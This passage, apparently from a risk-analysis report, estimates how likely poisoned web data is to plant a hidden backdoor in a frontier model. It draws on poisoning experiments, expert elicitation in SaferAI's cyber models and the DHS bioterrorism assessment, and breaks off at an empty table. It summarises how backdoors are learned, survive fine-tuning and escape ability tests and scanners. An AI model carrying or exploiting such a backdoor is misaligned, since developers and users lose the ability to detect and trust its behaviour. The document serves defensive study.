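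Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring what an agent does, for example by requiring human approval for risky commands. Such controls can limit the harm a backdoor causes, but they don't make one less likely to exist, so in a risk model they belong with the estimate of harm. Treating them as detection before release as well would count them twice.

### From success rates to probabilities

A success rate usually describes how one poisoned model responds to many prompts, but the analyst needs the probability that a training run produces a model with a working backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is an average over three training runs, and it could only be that high if all three produced a working backdoor. Three successes in three runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 37% on that probability.

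| Probability | Most direct evidence | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in | Graf and colleagues | 0.13% per planted comment | Random pages, one public set of filters |
| Learned | Souly and colleagues | At least 88% per run | 250 documents, gibberish after a fixed phrase |
| Learned and survives | Hu and colleagues | At least 37% per run | 500,000 documents, 4 billion parameters |
| Survives | Zhan and colleagues | 7% to 20% of triggered cases | Backdoor already in the model before fine-tuning |
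| Missed by ability tests | Hu and colleagues | Close to 100% | No trigger in the tests |
| Missed by a scanner | Microsoft | Low for the backdoors tested | Access to weights, fixed responses |

Multiplying down the column would be a mistake because it would combine the small number of documents that Souly and colleagues used with the backdoor survival that Hu and colleagues got from 2,000 times as many. The result would describe a backdoor that nobody has tested. A more careful analyst would choose one backdoor and one attacker, use only the results that closely match that choice, and widen the ranges for the rest.

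The behaviours are also simpler than many attackers would want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that Souly and colleagues' result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model complex data theft. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they leave open whether poison could teach an agent to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. The freight-company attack falls between these two cases, because the flaw is always a missing check but the surrounding code varies.

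All the models were much smaller than frontier ones, even those tested in commercial software. *Kerkoporta* (2026), for instance, reports tests of backdoored models inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but the models had only 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. That is a reasonable guess, but frontier developers use extra training stages on high-quality data, and nobody knows how those affect a backdoor.

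Most of these experiments also did not filter the poison. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put it straight into the training data. Quality filters are designed to remove gibberish, so the most reliably learned backdoor may be one of the least likely to get past them. Hu and colleagues' poison looked like ordinary technical writing and would be harder to catch. Graf and colleagues studied filters, but they trained their models on separate datasets in which they set the amount of poison themselves.

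Finally, every result applies only if someone tries to poison the training data. If an attempt has a 30% chance of leaving a hidden backdoor, and one training run in 1,000 faces a serious attempt, the probability of a hidden backdoor is 0.03% per run. If one run in ten faces a serious attempt, the probability is 3%. More experiments could make the 30% estimate more precise, but they would not help estimate how often attempts occur.

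## SaferAI's cyber risk models: expert estimates in a Bayesian network

Experiments can't show how many people will try to poison a model, so an analyst who wants a number has to rely on expert judgement. SaferAI, a research group that works on risk management, has used expert judgement to model AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models built as Bayesian networks. The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a government agency that steals missile designs.

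Each model gives the expected damage in dollars per year for three situations: attackers have no useful AI (the baseline), the best AI of October 2025, or an AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The models cover attacks that use AI, whereas data poisoning is an attack on AI, but the experts face a similar difficulty because they have to estimate things that nobody has counted.

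### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each model multiplies four factors:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In the scenario published in full, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The baseline is 10 gangs, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million:

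10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from a chain of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Each step's probability assumes the gang has completed the previous step.

| Step | Most likely chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
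| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the infected machines | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| **All steps** | **6.4%** |

The chance of completing a chain is P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂), and so on. A gang that has completed one step must have completed all the earlier ones, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the previous step. The experts' answers can then allow for dependence between steps. For example, a gang skilled enough to get in may also be better than average at later steps. Many attack graphs built on CVSS scores, by contrast, treat the steps as independent.

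Because of the shortcut, the network works only forwards. It can't give the probability of one tactic from evidence about another, so an investigator couldn't use it to reason back from a discovered attack to its likely cause.

If any one of several techniques is enough, the model combines them with the OR rule, and a separate rule covers techniques that exclude each other. Analysts often add a small probability for routes they haven't listed, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, sets it to zero for simplicity. Doing the same in a model of poisoning would be risky, because the diagnosis in the three-variable network depended heavily on a small probability of this kind.

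### Where the baseline comes from

The estimate of 10 gangs starts with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups that rent ransomware from its developers. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 of these are gangs of ten. They estimate that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 9, which they round to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

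They estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. The gang's working time allows about 150, past successes per person suggest 350, and the income needed to keep the gang together suggests 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to working time.

These estimates are rough, but outside evidence limits how wrong some of them can be. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the modelled gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2024 total at $813 million, so a tenfold error in the number of attempts or the size of the ransom would have been obvious.

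In another check, described in the companion paper, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, who could compare the numbers with known attacks. A reviewer would have much less to compare with a false estimate of the number of would-be poisoners.

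### Fifty estimates from each expert

To estimate how AI changes the baseline, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The experts discuss their answers in an online workshop. Here, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led the discussion.
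3. Each expert answers again alone.
4. The analysts combine the second set of answers.

In a typical question, the expert imagines an AI that can solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty, and estimates a gang's chance of getting into the network with its help. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose that percentage, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

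The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. The team had left out factors with a baseline of 85% or more, because AI could hardly raise them. One model can still take up to a month of part-time work, and the human experts gave estimates for only this one.

The experts' reasons may be more useful for assessing poisoning risk than their numbers. Some argued that AI wouldn't create many new gangs because the main barrier isn't technical. The ransomware group LockBit, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old published code without joining a known group. Specialists in poisoning could likewise disagree about whether attackers are few because the attack is difficult or because few people want to try it. Better tools would increase the number of attempts much more if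 the main obstacle is difficulty.

### Turning guesses into distributions

An expert's best guess and range have to become a probability distribution before software can combine them. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, they use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. If *m* is the most likely value, the mean is:

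(a + 4m + b) / 6

If we treat the range of 1 to 40 gangs as the minimum and maximum for simplicity, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, although the most likely number is 10. The published ranges for attempts and damage also extend further above their most likely values than below them. Using the means of all three quantities, with the same 6.4% chance of success, raises the annual damage from $102 million to about $180 million. Multiplying the most likely values therefore underestimates the expected loss when the ranges are skewed upwards.

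The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values many times and recording the results. In each run it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, then draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together.

Drawing all the factors in a simulated case from one expert keeps that person's estimates together. Suppose one expert thinks that 1 training run in 1,000 faces a serious attempt and that 10% of attempts succeed. Another thinks that 1 run in 10 faces an attempt and that half succeed. Their estimates of the risk per run are 0.01% and 5%, which average 2.5%. If the software chose an expert at random for each factor separately, the average would fall to 1.5%, and half the simulated cases would combine estimates in a way that matched neither expert's opinion.

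Even the 2.5% average doesn't represent either specialist's view. Almost all of it comes from the higher estimate, so a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that the other estimate was 500 times lower.

### Human and simulated experts

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. For poisoning, the number of attackers is also the quantity with the least evidence.

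To see whether the experts knew when to be unsure, the team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This tests consistency with the group, not accuracy. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, perhaps without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

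For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and asking it for estimates in each role. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

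Errors in quantities multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the correct value, or about 37 times too low. The actual gap was smaller, but at its widest the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The companion paper summarises earlier tests in which the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts, so the two human groups must have differed. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did, possibly because five profiles of one language model aren't independent opinions. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

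In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by governments. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found that the width of the ranges also played a part. The simulated experts often replaced a lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. If a range of 1 to 40 gangs becomes 5 to 15, with 10 still the most likely number, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10, which makes the risk appear to drop by about a quarter.

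The uncertainty within a single scenario is also very large. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' 90% range for annual damage was $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025, which largely overlaps the range of $30 million to $2.9 billion with an AI that could solve both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. They published the numbers so that other experts could find the estimates they disagree with. The comparisons need care too. Changing the width of a range can turn an increase in risk into a decrease, and for eight scenarios no human expert made a separate set of estimates, although one reviewed the simulated values for implausible ones.

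### The benchmarks behind the models

The experts' estimates depend on what an AI can do, which the team measured with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Some of the estimates are only weakly related to these benchmarks. For example, the models use Cybench to estimate whether a victim pays the ransom, because some of its tasks involve cryptography and good encryption might strengthen the gang's position. The team acknowledges that neither benchmark is ideal for modeling a negotiation.

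Converting a score into one of the levels the experts had considered requires further assumptions. The team ranked the BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

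The team also seems to have made a mistake in the setting for the human experts. Under its rule, the team should have used the hardest task among the first 14 that the experts had assessed. It chose one involving the program LibreChat and gave its rank as 13th, but its own table puts the LibreChat task that the experts assessed at 16th. With that ranking, the rule would have selected the task ranked 3rd, which would probably have lowered the human estimates for the AI of October 2025.

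AI has become much more capable since then, so the results for "current" AI are out of date. The estimates for an AI that can solve both benchmarks may now be more relevant, but they are the models' upper limit. The method requires benchmarks that the best systems can't yet solve. Once a system solves them all, the analysts have to choose harder ones and question the experts again.

The estimates lead to testable predictions. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues expect a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve BountyBench, large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. They add that the cause would be hard to prove, because AI and the attacks are changing at the same time. An equivalent prediction about poisoning would be even harder to check, since nobody is counting the attacks.

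### What is missing for poisoning

SaferAI starts with past attacks and estimates how AI changes them. The team favoured scenarios that had been common, so poisoning of frontier models would probably have failed the first selection. The companion paper acknowledges this bias and defends it on the grounds that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for cybercrime as a whole, but it doesn't help a developer who is worried about a particular new attack.

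The next table compares the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Ransomware | Poisoning of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Counts of gangs and their affiliates | A few visible activists and propaganda networks |
| Attempts | Victim counts, staffing, income | No agreed unit: a comment, a page or a campaign |
| Success | Security companies' data and case histories | Experiments, mostly on small models |
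| Damage | Surveys of victims | No confirmed case |

Only the row for success has much evidence about poisoning. Murray and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with attacks that don't yet happen. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any increase still gives zero, so the experts have to supply an absolute number, which Murray and colleagues call a different challenge from estimating a relative change. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, lists the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk in general.

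The multiplication also needs to change. For ransomware, the first three factors give the expected number of successful attacks, 128 a year, but a developer needs the chance that at least one poisoning attempt succeeds. Suppose 10 attackers each make two attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.2. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. But if they all depend on the same weakness in the developer's filter, they may all succeed or fail together, and the chance is then only 1%. The experts would therefore have to estimate how closely the attempts are linked as well as how many there are.

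The structure is still useful because separating the number of attackers from their chance of success stops an expert from hiding a guess about motives inside a technical estimate. The questions could also depend on measurements other than hacking benchmarks, such as the share of harmless test documents that get past a developer's filters. Simulated experts could produce hundreds of such estimates cheaply. However, they differed most from humans on quantities, and a language model has no published source for how many people are secretly trying to poison training data.

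### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The nine experts' estimates all had equal weight, although some experts may have been much better at estimating than others. The companion paper mentions simple calibration exercises but doesn't describe using the results to weight anyone's answers. Touzet and colleagues call for structured elicitation "with calibration", which means checking whether claims an expert considers 90% certain turn out to be true about 90% of the time.

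The best-known way to use such a check is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and middle values, 45% between the middle and highest values, and 5% above the highest.

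Suppose that with ten test questions, the true answers fall into these four groups 1, 4, 4 and 1 times for one expert, and 3, 2, 3 and 2 times for another. The analyst calculates how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*:

D = 2 × 10 × Σ s × ln(s / p)

D is 0.9 for the first expert and 10.6 for the second. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom gives the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, which is 0.83 for the first and 0.014 for the second. Cooke multiplies this probability by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone could avoid being wrong by giving enormous ranges. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 59 times the weight of the second. The analyst can also exclude experts whose probability falls below a chosen limit.

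Studies that use such tests have commonly found that experts are overconfident, with far fewer than 90% of the true answers falling inside their 90% ranges. Experts in the same study also tend to differ widely. Weighting experts by their scores has usually given better results than weighting them equally, although the advantage is smaller on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

For poisoning, an analyst could ask specialists to predict the results of experiments that researchers have finished but not yet published, such as how many planted documents will pass a filter or how much of a backdoor will remain after fine-tuning. Their scores would be a sensible basis for weighting their estimates of those stages in a real attack. The scores would be a poor guide to how well they can judge the number of attackers or their motives, because those are questions about people rather than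 model training. Specialists in intelligence or organised crime might judge these better, but they would need different test questions.

Small probabilities are also hard to test, because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence of how rare it is. An analyst would need hundreds of test questions to tell a true 0.1% from a true 1%, and few panels could answer that many. An expert who scores very well on questions about filters and fine-tuning could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about how often anyone attempts a serious attack, and an ordinary calibration test would probably not reveal the error.

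## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: scoring an attack with almost no history

The US government has already tried to estimate the probability of bioterrorist attacks, which hardly anyone had carried out. A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its methods. The assessment is classified, so most public knowledge of it comes from the council's 2008 review and DHS's reply.

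### Seventeen stages from plan to release

DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The assessment covered 28 biological agents, including anthrax, botulinum toxin and one engineered strain.

Battelle built an event tree, a diagram that starts from a single event and branches at each later stage. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities along that path, as in SaferAI's ransomware model. The tree had 17 stages, which the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* divides between the two sides.

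| Stages | What the branches represent | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often a group starts an attack | Attacker |
| 2 to 5 | Target, agent, method of spreading it, way of acquiring it | Attacker |
| 6 | Whether the authorities stop the acquisition | Defender |
| 7 to 11 | Where and how the group produces and processes the agent | Attacker |
| 12 | Whether the authorities stop production | Defender |
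| 13 | Transport and storage | Attacker |
| 14 and 15 | Whether the authorities stop the transport or the attack | Defender |
| 16 | Whether the group attacks again | Attacker |
| 17 | Whether anyone detects the release | Defender |

Multiplying the options at every stage gives about a billion possible paths, but many end early, for example when the group fails to make the agent. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios and the smallest had 1,184. Once a group has chosen an agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of 1 in 10 billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. If it caused 30,000 deaths, it would add 0.000003 expected deaths to the agent's risk, which is the total across all its scenarios.

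Because there were so few attacks to count, DHS got the probabilities from experts, most of them from Battelle. The experts gave an expected value and a range for each branch of the tree. Software turned these into probability distributions, drew 500 sets of values and solved the tree for each set.

Covering every choice of agent would have taken 896 estimates, because the choice came up at 32 points in the tree with 28 options each time. According to *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), DHS instead asked experts for one rating per agent, based on the "known preferences of terrorists". It rescaled the ratings at each of the 32 points and adjusted them for factors such as the agent's lethality. Washburn, a mathematician who reviewed the work for the council, worried that experts would interpret the question in different ways, and that those who had already allowed for lethality wouldn't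 know whether to change their answers. The ratings mattered a great deal because the three most likely agents together received 80% of the probability.

The main result was a chart ranking the 28 agents by expected deaths, with a range for each. DHS divided all the values by the total so that the averages added up to 1.

### Disputes over the mathematics

The clearest mistake concerned repeated attacks. Suppose a group has carried out one successful attack and continues until an attempt fails, and each further attempt succeeds with probability λ. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

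1 / (1 − λ)

DHS had used the formula 1 + λ / (1 + λ)². If λ is 0.9, this gives 1.25, but the correct answer is 10. Battelle's replacement, 1 + λ / (1 − λ)², gives 91.

DHS (2008) admitted the mistake but called it typographical. It argued that the results were unaffected because the formula changed only the frequency of attacks, which cancelled out when DHS divided each agent's risk by the total. This is true if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor. But in the tree, the chance of repeated attacks depends on the first stage, which also influences the target and, through it, the choice of agent, so the error may not have cancelled exactly.

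The committee that wrote the review also objected to dividing each agent's risk by the total. If detectors and quarantines cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, no number in the chart would change. DHS answered that officials in the White House and the department had asked for relative risk, and that leaving out the division when presenting results would be a "push of a button" change. Readers couldn't make that change themselves, because the 2006 report didn't give the total. The chart might have helped an official divide a fixed budget among the agents, but it wouldn't have helped them decide how large the budget should be.

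Another dispute was about the experts' ranges. If an expert thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the chance of following that branch is 0.2. The committee showed that only these averages affect the overall distribution of deaths, and recommended asking for single probabilities. DHS replied that without the ranges, officials would accept a ranking from 1 to 28 as sound. That seems a good reason to keep them, since two agents with largely overlapping ranges can't be ranked firmly. But Washburn pointed out that the ranges covered only the experts' uncertainty and left out the role of luck in how an attack turns out. They were therefore too narrow to show how bad an attack might be, especially with a contagious disease.

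The committee made at least one questionable criticism, that DHS's model of how diseases spread was too complex for the available data. DHS replied that the committee had examined a proposal for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 version had used this type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

### An attacker's choice as a chance event

The committee's main objection was that the tree treats the attacker's decisions, which make up 12 of the 17 stages, as chance events, like a valve failing in a reactor. Correcting the formulas would not have fixed this. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would rise, but the estimated probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

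In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members argued by analogy that, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is less convincing than the committee's other arguments. Any detailed scenario has a low probability, which is why an event tree adds up thousands of them, and a low estimate is not necessarily wrong because the event later happens. The analogy works better as a reminder that the attackers were looking for a plan that would succeed, rather than picking one at random.

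DHS answered that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences, and recalled that a committee member, Stephen Pollock, had said in a meeting that an analyst could do this. Such a probability may well be a reasonable forecast under present defences, but the government wanted to use the assessment to choose new defences, each of which could change the attacker's decision. The analysts would therefore have to give new probabilities for every defence under consideration.

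### What the committee recommended instead

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Research Council's review, suggests several ways to model an attacker who makes decisions. The simplest is to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Chance would still determine events such as whether the authorities intercept a shipment, but at each of the attacker's decisions the software would select the branch with the greatest expected damage. The chapter also suggests game theory and red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

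A further method was to calculate the best defence against an attacker who can see it. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, give an invented example with three possible attacks. With a budget of 3, the government can afford either of two programmes:

| Programme | Damage from attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
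| First (costs 2) | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second (costs 3) | 6 | 8 | 7 |

A planner confident that attack 2 is coming would choose the first programme. An attacker who sees that programme would switch to attack 1 and cause damage of 10, or 9 after emergency measures. The second programme limits the damage to 8, and dividing emergency measures between attacks 2 and 3 lowers it to 6.5. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend the second programme. Their method also calculates the attack probabilities from the attacker's best response, which is to choose attack 2 or 3 with equal probability.

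DHS objected that this amounts to planning for the worst case. The model assumes terrorists know which choices will kill the most people, although the government's own models can't always predict that. A realistic version would need to use the number of deaths terrorists expect to cause, and intelligence agencies know even less about those expectations than about terrorists' actions. The objection is serious if the model is meant to forecast an attack. It matters less if the aim is to find a defence that holds up against a well-informed attacker, and Brown and colleagues describe their model as conservative.

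The committee also wanted DHS to simplify the tree by removing the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, and by merging others. It argued that after any detected attack, people on both sides would behave differently and all the probabilities would need revising. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults under the supervision of an independent panel.

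### The department's response and the 2008 version

DHS thought this verdict was far too harsh. The committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and DHS saw little in the final report to justify the change. DHS also pointed to a simpler analysis it had run alongside the event tree, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend entirely on the tree's complicated structure, but weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because two methods that rely on similar judgements about terrorists can agree even if those judgements are wrong.

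For the 2008 version, DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks and adopted a revised scale of relative risk, which Pollock had helped to develop. It also added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the committee's findings. DHS promised to include "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates and planned research on decision models for the 2009 budget year. In 2011, critics still complained that DHS used expert probabilities instead of modeling how attackers decide.

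### How an attacker's information changes the answer

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) contains the most detailed version of that complaint. It replies to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues. Gerald Brown had served on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox is a risk analyst. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

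Ezell and colleagues recommend a familiar formula:

Risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequence

They argue that all such probabilities depend on what the analyst knows at the time, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a reactor failure. Brown and Cox reply that attackers act on their own information, which may be better than the defender's.

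In the main example, the attacker and defender both initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 of them by concentrating on the plan the attacker uses, or 800,000 by covering both plans, whichever one the attacker uses. A conventional analyst predicts plan B and defends against it alone, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.

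Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker then tries plan A. Defending against plan B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but covering both plans saves more:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they led to the wrong choice because they left out what the attacker could learn.

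A longer history of attacks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Brown and Cox give invented records of more than 2,000 attacks:

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B. A has the higher overall success rate only because skilled attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the last row would protect against A, which seems about four times as likely to succeed. If that protection pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

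Publishing the assessment can also change which attacks terrorists choose. They may avoid the attacks that the government ranks as most likely, because they expect strong defences there, which would make the ranking wrong. Or they may copy the attack that the government considers most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

### Two routes and one defence

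A small example with invented numbers shows how much the attacker's response can matter. Suppose a group will make one attempt, by route A or route B, and a success by either route would kill 1,000 people. Route A has a 50% chance of success and route B a 40% chance. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the group will choose A, perhaps because they are unsure of its skills. The expected number of deaths is:

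0.7 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 470

The government can spend its budget on defending route A, which lowers the chance of success there to 10%. If the probability that the group chooses route A stays at 70%, expected deaths fall by 60%, to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190. But if the group sees the new defences and takes route B, expected deaths fall by only 15%, to 400.

For the same money, the government could instead lower the chance of success to 25% on both routes.

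| Defence | Expected deaths if choices stay fixed | Expected deaths if the attacker takes the weaker route |
|---|---|---|
| Protect route A | 190 | 400 |
| Protect both routes partly | 250 | 250 |

The fixed probabilities favour protecting route A, but partly protecting both routes is much better against an attacker who adapts. If *s* is the chance that a group which would have chosen A switches to B, protecting A leaves 190 + 210 × *s* expected deaths. This exceeds the 250 expected from partly protecting both when *s* is above about 0.29, so the experts only need to judge whether *s* is higher or lower than that, not estimate it exactly.

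Attackers may also give up instead of switching routes. If every group that preferred route A gave up when it saw the defences, the expected number of deaths would fall to 120, and the fixed model would have underestimated the benefit. A probability of attack that ignores defences leaves out deterrence as well as displacement.

When it is unclear what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend listing the plausible sets of attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst result across them is least bad. In the example, that means partly protecting both routes if the attacker could plausibly switch completely from one to the other. They also recommend spending more on resilience, such as a power grid that keeps working after losing a substation, because its value depends less on guessing the target.

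### The reply from defenders of probabilistic analysis

Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, responded to Parnell and colleagues that governments and businesses had used probabilistic risk analysis for more than 30 years, in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, but acknowledged that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. They had earlier reviewed the literature and polled specialists for DHS, which concluded that asking experts for the probabilities of terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. Some of the specialists thought that analyzing terrorism without probabilistic methods would have serious shortcomings.

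The long record of event trees in industrial safety doesn't answer the objection that attackers adapt, because industrial equipment doesn't change its behavior to get around safeguards. But the critics' alternatives, such as decision trees, also need probabilities for events like a production failure or the police intercepting a shipment, and somebody has to judge what the attacker wants. The committee itself recommended decision models "in addition to using event trees".

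### When the assessment was judged useful

James Petro, the assessment's intended reader, worked for the White House's Homeland Security Council. He told the committee that the relative priorities were useful to him and his staff. His opinion shows that the ranking met a need, but not that it was accurate.

The committee praised DHS for setting out the steps of an attack and identifying the agents to assess. It also thought event trees could help focus attention where uncertainty is high or where a new defence could have the greatest effect. Comparing agents makes sense for decisions about particular agents, such as which vaccine to develop, but is less helpful for assessing a measure that works against many. Washburn noted that a measure effective against all contagious diseases might look unattractive because most of those diseases ranked low individually.

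The committee wanted the results used for spending decisions to show at least the rough size of the probabilities and the harm, though it didn't think precise values were possible or necessary. It also wanted DHS to document the calculations and sources well enough for other scientists to check them, and to make the model fast enough to test new assumptions.

Brown and Cox identify a case in which the conventional analysis gives the right answer. Suppose the attacker's research can only change plan B's chance of success from 60% to 40% or 80%, and plan A's from 30% to 25% or 35%. Plan B remains the better choice whatever the attacker learns, so the defender can predict that the attacker will choose it and should concentrate on defending against it.

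## A worked Bayesian network for one poisoning route

Some defensive choices are right whatever an attacker knows. Similarly, a small Bayesian network can show which conclusions about poisoning hold even when almost nothing is known about the attackers. The network here covers one route, in which an outsider puts poisoned pages on the web, a developer crawls them, and one training run produces a frontier model with a hidden backdoor. All the probabilities are illustrative.

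No Bayesian network for this route seems to have been published. SaferAI's models are probably the closest, but they cover attacks that use AI. Other recent work maps the dependencies between parts of an AI system. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that an attacker who can change a training dataset at will can influence the resulting model, but usually has less control over the model than over the data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that earlier research covers only fragments of the supply chain and doesn't model its full dependency structure. These maps help an analyst draw the network's arrows but don't supply its probabilities.

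### Five conditional steps

| Step | Question | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
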